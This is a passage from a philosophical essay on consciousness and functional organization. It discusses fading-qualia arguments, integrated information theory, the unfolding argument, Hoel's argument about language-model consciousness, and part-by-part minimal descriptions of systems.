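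That requirement would not deal with Maudlin's example of an ordinary brain. He imagines an instrument that records every neuron's firing and finds exactly the same pattern during two periods, although somebody cut a connection in between that was unused in both. Researchers would surely conclude that the person had the same experience both times. According to Maudlin, a computationalist has to allow that the person may have been conscious only the first time. This seems overstated, since one cut connection changes very little of a brain's organization, and a computationalist could expect any change in experience to be just as small. The problem becomes serious only if somebody cuts a great many unused connections.

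### Deleting the unused branches

Mark Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, adapts the fading qualia argument to construct a gradual case of this kind. He imagines a robot, R1, whose program has the fine-grained organization of a conscious system. A second robot, R2, passes through the same states in the same order but cannot do anything else. Both face a red square and repeatedly report its colour.

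Bishop deletes, one at a time, the branches of R1's program that R1 does not take with this input, until only one path remains and R1 has become a copy of R2. Neighbouring robots in the series differ only by a stretch of program that goes unused with this input. If R1 sees bright red and R2 does not, deleting an unused branch must have changed the experience at some stage. Bishop finds this implausible and concludes that R2 sees what R1 sees. He also argues, following Putnam, that one can map the states of any open physical system onto R2's sequence of states. If running a program were enough for experience, experience would then be everywhere, and he takes this to refute functionalism.

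Chalmers answers that it is not obvious how the deletions would work in an automaton with parts. In the crossed machine, for example, state X leads to Y on an input of 0 and to W on an input of 1. To delete only the branch to W, we must make the machine go to Y on either input. The part that holds a would then follow its usual rule except when a is 0, b is 1 and u is 1, so its next value would depend on its current value, which it did not do before. The deletion therefore adds a causal connection instead of just removing one. Cutting the wire from u is simpler, but it removes the machine's response to the input in all four states.

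Chalmers is willing to grant that some gradual process of this kind is possible. His main reply is that it would also gradually destroy the robot's cognitive states, such as its beliefs. Joe is a problem because he keeps all his beliefs while his experience fades. In Bishop's series, belief and experience could fade together, so no robot would have to be conscious and rational yet badly wrong about what it sees.

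The reply is easiest to accept for belief. Believing that the square is red plausibly includes being disposed to say something else if it turns blue, and the deletions remove that disposition. A toothache seems different, because Maudlin describes experiences as events that take place completely within a period of time, while intelligence and understanding look more like capacities. Someone who shares this view can accept that the robot's beliefs fade and still find it odd that its experience of red fades too, when everything that actually happens inside it stays the same. But this is a separate intuition about what experience depends on, and the implausibility of Joe's condition doesn't support it.

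Bishop also argues that a loss of sensitivity to input cannot matter by itself. Suppose that the link between R1's camera and its image memory is damaged, so that the memory always contains a red square. R1 will now report red whatever is in front of it, yet its program receives the same data as before, so its experience should be the same. Chalmers can accept all of this. He considers it important that the cognitive processes behind the senses would respond differently to different signals, and in a blind system they still would. He thinks it most plausible that an ordinary person and a blind person are both conscious, but that a humanoid programmed to go through one fixed series of brain states is not. The damaged R1 resembles the blind person, and R2 resembles the humanoid.

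Chalmers admits that it may be hard to see how an unused disposition could affect experience, but replies that this is equally hard to see for any physical property. If a contingent law connects the two, it could depend on what a system would do just as well as on what it is doing. This makes his position coherent but gives no positive reason to prefer such a law. His evidence is the verdict about the humanoid, which Bishop would not share.

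If unused transitions turned out not to matter, a description of the actual process could omit them without losing anything important, but it would still have to include the right causal connections. Maudlin allows that silicon or hydraulic brains might be conscious, and even that the right computational structure might be necessary for experience, but he adds that physical activity in the system must directly support that structure. Having causal states does not guarantee this, since even the film of the two clerks' flags has them.

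## Whether the omitted wiring matters to experience

The crossed machine and the parity machine behave alike, but their parts affect each other differently. A description that omits this difference loses something about experience only if experience depends on how a system's parts are connected. Scientific theories of consciousness differ on whether it does, and their supporters disagree about whether any experiment could settle the matter.

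### What the leading theories imply

Supporters of integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, start from features they find in every experience, such as unity, and work out what a physical system must be like to have them. This leads them to a quantity called Φ (phi), which measures how far a system is more than a collection of separate processes. To calculate it, one imagines cutting the connections that run in one direction between two groups of parts, and measures how much this changes the system's causal structure. Φ is the change made by the least damaging cut. In a feed-forward system, influence runs only from earlier parts to later ones. There are no backward connections, so a cut in that direction changes nothing. Φ is therefore zero, and according to the theory the system has no experience.

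Recurrent processing theory is Victor Lamme's view that visual experience requires signals to loop back to earlier stages of processing. On this view, the first sweep of signals from the eyes is unconscious. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiments behind the theory. When people consciously saw a figure, activity in the first visual area of the cortex rose after about 100 milliseconds. It did not rise when a second image masked the figure or when the subjects were under anaesthesia.

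Global workspace theory is harder to classify. *The Role of Top-Down Modulation in Shaping Sensory Processing Across Brain States* groups it with integrated information theory, because supporters of both hold that feed-forward processing alone is not conscious. But one can also define the workspace by its function of selecting information and making it available to many other processes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* mentions that conventional computer systems seem able to implement such features.

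Causal-role functionalists think the relations among mental states matter as well as behaviour, so on their view the omitted wiring could matter to experience if it changes those relations. A system whose neurons are connected differently is not a functional isomorph of the original, so Chalmers's invariance principle does not imply that its experience would be the same or different.

| View | Feed-forward system that behaves like a conscious recurrent one | Computer that simulates every neuron |
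|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | no experience | next to none |
| Recurrent processing theory | no experience | depends on whether simulated loops count |
| Global workspace theory | depends on whether it still has a workspace | same experience, if the workspace is defined by its job |
| Invariance principle | no verdict | same experience, if the neurons' causal pattern survives |

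### The unfolding argument

Doerig and colleagues call integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory "causal structure theories" because both tie consciousness to the way a system's parts interact. They argue that all such theories are either false or outside science.

The unfolding argument starts from theorems showing that recurrent and feed-forward networks can both approximate any input-output function as closely as one likes. So for any recurrent network, there is a feed-forward one with the same input-output function. Converting the first into the second is called unfolding.

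The lamp device shows what unfolding involves. Component B stays at 1 after a press because its next value depends on its present one. A feed-forward replacement has to store the presses instead. It could use a chain of 100 parts, where the first copies the button and each of the others copies the part before it. The lamp is on if an odd number of parts are at 1. After a single press, a 1 travels along the chain and the lamp comes on as it does in the original, apart from a small difference in timing. But after 100 steps the 1 drops off the end and the lamp goes out, whereas the original lamp would stay on. With a longer chain, the lamp would stay on for longer but still go out.

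Supporters of integrated information theory accept that such replacements are possible. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, the 2014 statement of the theory, gives an example with the same kind of chain. A strongly integrated system and a feed-forward one behave identically over at least four time steps, which covers 9⁴ (6,561) input states. The integrated system has Φ above zero in every state, while the feed-forward system is unconscious.

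The unfolding argument has four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in this field depend on people's reports about their experience.
2. For any recurrent system, there are feed-forward systems with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment that relies on physical measurement can tell two such systems apart, unless it measures their internal workings.
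4. Researchers cannot treat brain activity as a sign of consciousness in advance, because they are trying to find out how the two are related.

Suppose two robots take part in a masking experiment, one with a recurrent network and the other with its unfolded, feedforward counterpart. Both report seeing the figure on the same trials. If the first robot's reports support recurrent processing theory, the second's count against it. If the theory's defenders answer that the second robot is unconscious whatever it reports, no result could count against the theory. Stimulating the networks with electrodes would not help, since Doerig and colleagues treat the stimulation as another input. They also raise the converse problem, that a recurrent network with high Φ could reproduce everything measurable about a sleeping person.

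At most, this shows that nobody could test the theories on such robots. It doesn't show that the feed-forward robot has experiences. The robot's reports are evidence of experience only if systems of its kind can tell what they are experiencing, which is close to the premise about introspection that Chalmers needs for Joe.

### Which evidence counts

Critics have attacked most of the premises. The psychologist Marius Usher rejected the second in 2021. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, also deny that every recurrent network has a robust feed-forward equivalent. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* gives some reasons to doubt the equivalence. The unfolded, feed-forward system matches the original only if both start from the same conditions and run undisturbed. After an intervention, the unfolded system tends to diverge from the original, and it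 cannot repair its structure. Unfolding a network as large as the brain might also take more than astronomical resources, even for a few hundred milliseconds of activity.

These points weaken the example more than the argument. Usher and colleagues report that the argument's proponents have a second version, which replaces the feed-forward network with a computer simulation of a brain. A robot controlled by this simulation would pass the same tests of consciousness as a person, without anyone having to unfold a network.

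In 2020, Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues objected that the argument ignores first-person experience. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), they would in effect add "except for consciousness" to claims such as the third premise. Usher and colleagues, who include Tsuchiya, illustrate the objection with someone who is awake and looks attentively at a clear, unmasked picture. A researcher can infer, without waiting for a report, that this person sees the picture, because she knows that she would see it herself. The inference requires the other person to be like her in relevant ways. The feed-forward robot is not, and the cerebellum, a largely feed-forward part of the human brain, seems to have no particular role in consciousness.

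Johannes Kleiner's reply, also from 2020, concerns the fourth premise. Usher and colleagues follow him in arguing that researchers can use brain measurements to test a theory without assuming it is true. For example, researchers could use magnetic pulses to disrupt recurrent activity in one visual area, perhaps in their own brains, and find out whether their experience changes. They would not need recurrent processing theory to interpret the result.

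This answers the charge of circularity, but the experiment would not show that the loops matter in themselves, because disrupting a loop also disrupts whatever it does for the rest of the brain. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to replace the loop with something that does the same job. The subject would then report no change, whether or not her experience had changed. Usher and colleagues suggest testing theories of consciousness on human beings for now and leaving very different systems aside. This is reasonable advice, but it leaves open whether a system with different wiring would have the same experience.

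Usher and colleagues also argue that the unfolding argument proves too much. Many different algorithms, as well as many different wirings, can compute the same input-output function. For example, a program could add 5 to its input and then subtract it without changing its output. If nobody can test a theory that treats behaviourally identical systems differently, then theories about algorithms are as unscientific as theories about wiring. Kleiner applied this argument to global workspace theory, since a lookup table could match the behaviour of a system with a workspace.

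The proponents of unfolding reply that a lookup table also has a workspace if "workspace" is defined functionally, and that no theorem shows that the same behaviour is possible with and without a workspace. Usher and colleagues answer that a workspace and a table look like different algorithms, and that anyone who counts them as the same is judging by behaviour alone. Usher and colleagues seem to be right, because a table has a current position but no separate processes that could share information.

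Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) raise a different objection in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*. They say that integrated information theory separates experience from everything measurable, so we could no longer trust reports about experience. Yet the theory's axioms rest on such reports, so accepting the theory undermines the reasons for accepting it. A supporter can answer that in humans, the brain's integrated structure causes the reports. Similarly, a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature, even though someone could build a device that displayed the same number whatever the temperature. But this answer assumes that the human case is the normal one.

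### Feed-forward systems of the same size

Unfolded networks usually have many more parts than the originals, but Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, constructed feed-forward systems with exactly as many parts and states as the originals. Without these systems, one might suspect that Φ measures something useful, such as doing a job with few parts.

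Their smaller example has two parts, an AND gate and an OR gate, and each reads the states of both. The AND gate goes to 1 only if both parts are at 1, and the OR gate goes to 1 if at least one part is. The system has no inputs and moves from state to state.

The construction first divides the four states into two equal groups whose members always move together. The groups {00, 11} and {01, 10} qualify because every state leads to a state in its own group. A new first part records the group and copies its own value at each step. A new second part records which of the group's two states the system is in. The second part's next value can depend on both parts, and here it is an OR gate, but the first part takes no input from the second.

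| Original state (AND, OR) | Next original state | New label (COPY, OR) | Next new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 11 | 11 | 01 | 01 |
| 10 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| 01 | 01 | 11 | 11 |

The two systems have the same state-transition diagram under different labels. The original has Φ above zero in every state, and the new one has Φ = 0.

A larger example has three gates and eight states. One gate is an XOR, and the other two are XNORs, which output 1 when their inputs match. In the feed-forward replacement, one part flips at every step, the second keeps its value, and the third copies the second. In the original, Φ is above zero in four states and undefined in the other four because no state leads to them. In the replacement, Φ is zero.

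Some parts of these replacements still depend on their own earlier values, but Hanson and Walker call the systems feed-forward because no influence returns from a later part to an earlier one. The parts that copy their own values can hold them indefinitely, so these systems have no time limit, unlike the chain of 100 parts for the lamp.

The method does not work for every system, because keeping the size the same requires symmetry in the transitions. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that any finite automaton has a feed-forward version, but that version may need more states. Hanson and Walker note that some eight-state systems cannot be built from only three two-valued parts without feedback.

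Hanson and Walker conclude that a measure of consciousness should give the same value for any two systems with the same state-transition diagram. They ask what the original system experiences, as it goes through its states, that the replacement does not. This is a good challenge to anyone who hoped that Φ would explain a difference in what systems can do or how efficiently they do it. It is weaker as an argument about experience, because their criterion amounts to describing a system by a finite-state automaton, so the crossed machine and the parity machine would also need to have the same experiences.

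The wiring also makes a causal difference. If both systems in the table are at 00 and somebody flips the second part, the original settles at 01, while the replacement settles in the state that corresponds to the original's 11. Hanson and Walker accept that consciousness could depend on this kind of physical difference, but they see no way to test the idea. Supporters of integrated information theory think consciousness does depend on such differences. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* allows that a system that stays in one state and does nothing may still have an experience, because what a system does reveals only some of its causal structure.

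### Substituting one system for another

Kleiner and Erik Hoel turned the unfolding argument into a general test for theories in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020). A theory fails the test if its predictions about a system's experience, usually based on the system's internal workings, do not match what researchers infer about that experience, usually from the system's reports and behaviour.

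Suppose one can replace any system in an experiment with another that behaves identically. If the theory's predictions change while the inferences stay the same, the theory will be wrong about one of the two systems in every such experiment. If the predictions can never change unless the inferences do, the theory can never be wrong, and testing it teaches nothing. Behaviourism is the plainest example of such a theory, which Hoel calls trivial. Kleiner and Hoel see only a narrow space between the two outcomes.

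In *No Substitute for Functionalism*, Ganesh (2020) argues that a broad class of functionalist theories is safe because no such substitutions exist for them. A theory based only on inputs and outputs, for example, must make the same prediction for every system with the same behaviour. Hoel answers this kind of criticism by calling such a theory trivial.

*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) extends the dilemma to theories about algorithms by replacing the program a system runs with the shortest program that computes the same function. If a theory's predictions differ between the two programs, the substitution produces a mismatch. If they never differ, the predictions depend only on the function, since the function alone determines which program is shortest, and the program the system actually runs is irrelevant.

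The dilemma also applies to minimal predictive descriptions. A theory on which experience depends on the causal states of a person's behaviour would be trivial in Hoel's sense, because systems that behave identically share those states. If the causal states also cover the firing of her neurons, the theory is open to the substitution argument.

In either case, the dilemma concerns what researchers can learn. A trivial theory could still be true. A mismatch refutes a theory only if the inference from behaviour to experience is correct for both the substitute and the original, and someone who doubts that a lookup table's reports are evidence of experience has no reason to draw that inference for the table.

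### Hoel's argument about language models

Hoel uses the dilemma to argue that current large language models are not conscious. He considers a basic model whose connections stay fixed during use. Known methods can convert such a model, at least approximately, into a recurrent network, then a feed-forward network with a single hidden layer, and finally a lookup table, all with the same outputs. He argues that only a trivial theory could count the table as conscious, so a nontrivial theory that counts the language model as conscious must rely on a property lost during these conversions. Substituting one system for another would then change the theory's predictions about consciousness but not the inferences drawn from the outputs, which would refute the theory.

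For inputs of 1,000 word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000, the final table would need about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ rows. That size matters little to Hoel, who needs only a well-defined substitute. He also thinks one could perhaps build the chain for a very small model.

The conclusion depends on some contestable steps. Hoel defines a non-conscious system as one that only a trivial theory could count as conscious, and he assumes that trivial theories are false. Without that assumption, as he says, he shows only that no informative theory could count these models as conscious. His treatment of the table is also awkward. If a theory implies that a language model is conscious and the table is not, Hoel counts this as a mismatch, because the two give the same answers. Yet he too thinks the table is unconscious, so on his own view the theory would be right about the table, and it would be wrong to infer consciousness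 from the table's answers. He responds that a defender would need a reason independent of any theory to think the model conscious but not its substitutes. That is a fair demand, but failing to meet it would show only that the claim that the model is conscious lacks support, not that it is false.

The dilemma also threatens theories about human beings. Hoel thinks people may escape it because they keep learning, so no fixed network or table can stand in for them. He presents this as a positive result for theories that tie consciousness to continual learning. But a workbook like Pelczar's switches sheets depending on what has happened, and a large enough one could match a person's learning over a lifetime. For his argument to work, Hoel needs a reason to exclude tables that cover whole histories.

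### Exact simulation and the fading argument

Tononi and Koch (2014) contradict Chalmers's principle in *Consciousness*, writing that digital computers would experience "next to nothing" even if they behaved as we do and faithfully simulated the human brain.

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied integrated information theory to pairs of small systems of on-off units. In each pair, one system was a basic stored-program computer that simulated the other with full functional equivalence. They found that, under the theory, the two could still differ in experience, whatever the simulated system did. They conclude that a computer could perhaps simulate every neuron in a person's brain without having the person's experience. Their calculations show what the theory implies, and show something about experience itself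 only if the theory is correct.

The implication may seem surprising because, as *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out, the theory describes causal structures as probabilistic automata, which ordinary computers can implement. It follows because the theory counts a system's physical connections, regardless of what the software does at a higher level. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which criticizes the theory's verdict on simulated brains, reports that Tononi and Koch expect a computer's Φ to be very low because what each transistor does next depends on only a tiny fraction of the others. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), the machine would probably break down into many parts without any meaningful causal structure, whatever program it ran.

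*What we are is more than what we do* allows that a silicon brain would be conscious as we are if its physical causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. So a supporter of the theory could agree with Chalmers about a brain with one chip per neuron, provided the chips affected each other as neurons do. They would disagree about the next stage, when a central computer takes over the chips' work and, like the clerk, keeps a record for each neuron. Chalmers counts this system as an isomorph too, but the many direct connections are gone, and a processor now updates the records in turn.

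In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma argue that critics cannot dismiss a simulation merely because it is a simulation. They must name a structure that matters to consciousness and that the simulation lacks. Integrated information theory proposes one, so the question is whether that structure matters.

A defender of the fading argument can raise this question by imagining a patient whose brain is half neurons and half records in a central computer. The computer sends her remaining neurons the usual signals, so she describes the basketball game as before. According to integrated information theory, her experience has presumably changed a great deal, since half of the physical connections that supported it are gone. If she is still conscious, she is as badly mistaken about her experience as Joe is about his, even though her functional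 organization has not changed.

Supporters of the theory can put a sharp break in the series without adding a new law. They hold that no part of a system can belong to two experiences at once, so among overlapping candidates only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Suppose, for illustration, that Φ for the patient's whole brain falls from 10 to 8, 6 and then 4 as the computer takes over, while a group of her remaining neurons stays at 5. Once Φ for the whole brain falls below 5, the whole brain stops being conscious and the smaller group becomes conscious instead. This break is less arbitrary than the sudden disappearance Chalmers had in mind, because all the quantities could change gradually. But the difficulty remains, because the patient's Φ drops from 10 to 6 before the break without her noticing anything, and after the break the smaller group has an experience that is unlikely to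 match her spoken reports.

They could also accept that she is mistaken. *What we are is more than what we do* treats consciousness as a matter of being rather than doing. On that view, we should expect mismatches between experience and report in unusual systems. As with Joe, evidence about introspection in ordinary brains cannot rule this out. The force of the patient's case against the theory therefore depends on the strength of the theory's independent support. Someone who finds the axioms compelling can accept her error as a strange consequence, while someone still undecided has a reason to doubt the step from the axioms to physical wiring.

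The fading argument is a more serious problem for recurrent processing theory. Suppose surgeons replace only the patient's visual region with an unfolded network that has enough memory to last the whole game. If visual experience requires loops inside that region, she sees nothing while sincerely describing yellow uniforms. This is as hard to accept as the same claim about the woman with the visual workbook. Lamme could accept it by giving up Chalmers's premise about introspection, as Block is willing to do.

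## Minimal descriptions that keep the parts

A whole-brain workbook and an unfolded network both lose the brain's division into neurons. The chips in the replacement stories keep that division, but each chip only has to perform its neuron's local function, so it may have far fewer internal states than the neuron did. Surgeons could therefore always use the smallest chip that performs this function. The resulting brain would have all its original connections, and every component would be as simple as its local function allows.

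We can call this procedure part-by-part minimization. If Chalmers's arguments succeed for chips in general, they succeed for the smallest ones, so the procedure preserves experience. His critics' replies about Joe apply equally to a patient with minimal chips.

### A component with four states

In the crossed machine, part a goes to 1 if exactly one of b and the input u is at 1. Part b copies a, and the output is 1 when a and b differ. Suppose an engineer replaces b with a bulkier unit that has four internal states:

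| State of the unit | Signal it sends | Next state if a is 0 | Next state if a is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0 | L | N |
| L | 0 | K | M |
| M | 1 | L | N |
| N | 1 | K | M |

K and L both send 0, but they never lead to the same state. If a is 0, K leads to L and L leads to K. If a is 1, K leads to N and L leads to M, which both send 1. No later signal can reveal whether the unit was in K or L, and the same is true of M and N. The states in each pair differ only in an internal tick, which alternates at every step and affects nothing outside the unit.

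The smallest device with the same local function therefore has two states, one for K and L and one for M and N. It is simply the original part b. Minimizing the machine as a whole goes further:

| Description | Parts | Joint states |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing simplified | a and the four-state unit | 8 |
| Minimized part by part | a and b | 4 |
| Minimized as a whole, from inputs and outputs | one toggle | 2 |

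Part-by-part minimization preserves the effects of tampering with a part. Changing the unit's state from K to M reverses every later output of the machine, as does flipping b from 0 to 1 in the simpler description. Changing the state from K to L affects nothing outside the unit, and nothing in the simpler description corresponds to that change.

The two methods differ most for a person who is completely paralysed. She produces no outputs, so a minimal description based on her inputs and outputs has a single state, as it would for a stone. Part-by-part minimization keeps her neurons in the description because they still affect one another.

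### The condition

A coarse-graining is a map that groups several detailed states into one. Let s₁, s₂, …, sₙ be the states of a system's components, and let u be the input. Part-by-part minimization uses a separate map gᵢ for each component, so it takes the joint state

(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) to (g₁(s₁), g₂(s₂), …, gₙ(sₙ))

The grouped states must also change by a rule that mentions nothing finer. For each component there has to be a rule Fᵢ such that, for every combination of states and every input,

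gᵢ(next sᵢ) = Fᵢ(g₁(s₁), …, gₙ(sₙ), u)

The toggle's value is the parity of a and b, which neither part determines alone, so the toggle does not come from separate maps. Having separate maps is also not enough. If we merge the two values of b and leave a unchanged, each part has its own map, but a's next value depends on which value b had, and the description no longer includes that.

Putting all of each component's states into one group would trivially satisfy both requirements, so the condition must also let states share a group only if they send the same signals. The smallest device with a given local function automatically meets this added requirement. Replacing a component with this device also leaves every other component's inputs unchanged, so the components can be replaced in any order.

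Chalmers's definition of functional organization fixes the number of states of each component, so the machine with the four-state unit and the crossed machine have different functional organizations. But if K and L count as one state, and M and N as another, the two machines are isomorphs.

When a neuron responds partly at random, the device that replaces it must send each signal with the same probability as the neuron would. One can then apply the causal states for systems with inputs to a single component, treating its neighbours' signals as the inputs. If two neurons share a source of noise, such as a chemical in the fluid around them, the description must include that source as a component or an input. Otherwise the two devices would have independent noise, and the neurons' tendency to fire together would disappear.

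### Different components, different results

Suppose the four-state unit consists of two parts. In one version, the first part holds the signal and the second holds the tick. Nothing depends on the tick, so part-by-part minimization reduces the second part to a single state, which effectively removes that part.

In another version, one part holds the tick and the other holds a code, which is 0 if the tick and the signal match and 1 if they differ. The unit must combine the two parts to determine its signal. Both parts now affect the signal, so neither can lose a state. The minimal description of the machine then has eight joint states if the unit counts as two components, four if it counts as one, and two if the whole machine counts as one.

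The claim that minimization preserves experience is therefore stronger when the components are larger. As with the workbooks, the replacement arguments support this claim when the component is a visual region, but not when it is large enough to contain the processes behind a person's judgments.

### Which inputs the device must handle

A device could respond correctly to every possible combination of inputs, or only to the inputs it will actually receive. If the crossed machine starts with a at 0 and b at 1, and u is always 0, both parts alternate between 0 and 1. An engineer could replace first b and then a with a clock that ignores the other part. Every signal would stay the same, but the parts would no longer affect each other.

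Chalmers's arguments do not support replacements like these. If surgeons replaced a patient's neurons with clocks one at a time, she would say the right things at the basketball game as long as everything happened as planned. But each replacement would remove some of her capacity to respond if events went differently, and Chalmers replied to Bishop that beliefs fade along with such capacities. So the procedure would not leave her rational but badly wrong about her experience.

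A compromise would require each device to handle any input that the rest of the system could send it. The patient would then keep her capacity to respond to whatever might happen at the game, so the fading argument would still apply to her. However, the smallest device might no longer be unique. Suppose a component has three states, F, G and H, which differ only in how they respond to one input. The component outputs 0 in F and 1 in H, and the rest of the system never sends that input while the component is in G. One can merge G with F or with H, but not with both, and there is no reason to prefer either choice.

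The compromise also fails for systems without inputs. If such a system starts in a known state and nothing in it is random, its parts can receive only one sequence of signals, so clocks could again replace them all. That would destroy the organization that, according to Chalmers, the mind depends on even in a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed. Requiring devices to handle every combination of inputs avoids both problems but makes some devices larger.

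### Local causal states

Shalizi (2003), in *Optimal Nonlinear Prediction of Random Fields on Networks*, extended causal states to networks by giving each node a state of its own. He assumes that influence travels along the links at a limited speed. The past light-cone of a node, a term he borrows from relativity, contains its present value and all the earlier values, at any node, that could have affected it. Its future light-cone contains all the later values that it could affect. Two past light-cones p and q are equivalent if

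P(future light-cone | p) = P(future light-cone | q)

A node's local causal state is the class that contains its past light-cone.

Shalizi chose this definition because the overall pattern of a large network never repeats in a data set of reasonable size, so one cannot estimate causal states for the network as a whole. Predicting each node from its own past is easier, but ignoring the influence of other nodes adds uncertainty or systematic error. Shalizi proves that local causal states avoid this loss. Together, the local causal states of all the nodes at one time predict the network's future as well as its full history does.

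Part-by-part minimization also gives each component its own state, but it groups that component's internal states and treats its neighbours' signals as inputs, whereas a local causal state groups the histories of a whole neighbourhood. *Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures* (Rupe and Crutchfield, 2018) illustrates the difference with rows of cells, each at 0 or 1. Under rule 54, a cell changes its value if at least one of its two neighbours is at 1, and otherwise keeps it. From a random start, large areas settle into a background in which rows of repeated 0001 alternate with rows of repeated 1110.

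Rupe and Crutchfield find eight local causal states in this background, four for each kind of row. The three 0s in 0001 are each in a different local causal state. At the next step, the middle one stays at 0 and the other two change to 1. But a cell has only two states of its own, and they affect its neighbours differently, so part-by-part minimization leaves the cells as they are. The local causal states contain information about a cell's position in the pattern, which the cell itself does not store.

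Local causal states therefore preserve the locations of the parts, but they do not come from a separate map for each part. They come closer to meeting the requirement about change. Shalizi argues that a node's next local state depends on earlier local states only through the states of the node and its neighbours one step before. But his method takes the network's links as given and relies on observing the network rather than intervening on it. A row of independent clocks set to display the background pattern would have the same eight local causal states, although no cell would affect any other. Rupe and Crutchfield say that local causal states do not detect direct causal relationships.

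### Closed levels of description

One can follow a computer program without knowing what the electrons in the machine are doing. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, ask when a coarse description of a natural system is self-contained in this way. They compare a detailed process with a coarse process derived from it, and define three kinds of closure:

- Informational closure: the past of the coarse process predicts its future as well as the past of the detailed process does.
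- Causal closure: if one groups detailed histories by what they imply for the coarse future, and then groups coarse histories in the same way, the two sets of groups match one to one.
- Computational closure: the causal states of the coarse process are a coarse-graining of the causal states of the detailed one.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. The review *Emergence* (2025) adds that both are more restrictive than computational closure. This is true if the coarse description depends only on the detailed state at the same moment, but it can fail for others, such as one that reports the detailed state one step late.

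Computational closure guarantees little. In one of their examples, a process has four detailed states, which the coarse description sorts into two groups of two. The coarse record looks like a series of coin tosses, so it has a single causal state and counts as computationally closed, even though the detailed state determines each next outcome.

Their example of a gas satisfies all three definitions. A container has two connected chambers and n molecules. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the first chamber, that number falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. With 40 molecules, 10 of them in the first chamber, the probabilities are q/4 and 3q/4. These probabilities don't depend on which 10 molecules are there, so one can predict later numbers in the first chamber from the current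 number alone.

This description has 41 states, whereas the 40 molecules can be arranged in about 1.1 trillion ways. The description doesn't include individual molecules. Part-by-part minimization would keep all 40, because moving any one changes the count.

Closure does not preserve the division into parts in the crossed machine either. If the detailed and coarse records both include the inputs, the toggle is a causally closed description of that machine, because the current parity and input determine the next parity. The parity machine has the same closed descriptions, since a fixed dictionary translates its states into those of the crossed machine. Closure therefore does not distinguish a machine in which one part holds the parity from one in which no part does. A part-by-part minimization is also causally closed when both records include the inputs, but each component must also have its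 own map.

Rosas and colleagues also apply their definitions to a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which on-off neurons tend to settle into stored patterns. For each pattern, a number between −1 and 1 measures how closely the current activity matches it. Together, these numbers determine every neuron's probability of being on at the next step, so they form a causally closed description. A network that stores five patterns needs only five numbers, however many neurons it has.

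They take this to show how different physical systems could run equivalent software-like processes, but add that the causal relations at the detailed level limit which processes a system can run. A device that kept track of the five numbers could send all the network's signals with the right probabilities. If the network were a small module in someone's brain, the replacement arguments would support replacing it with the device. If it were the whole brain, the arguments would support only simplifying each neuron, and the neurons in this model are already as simple as their local functions allow.
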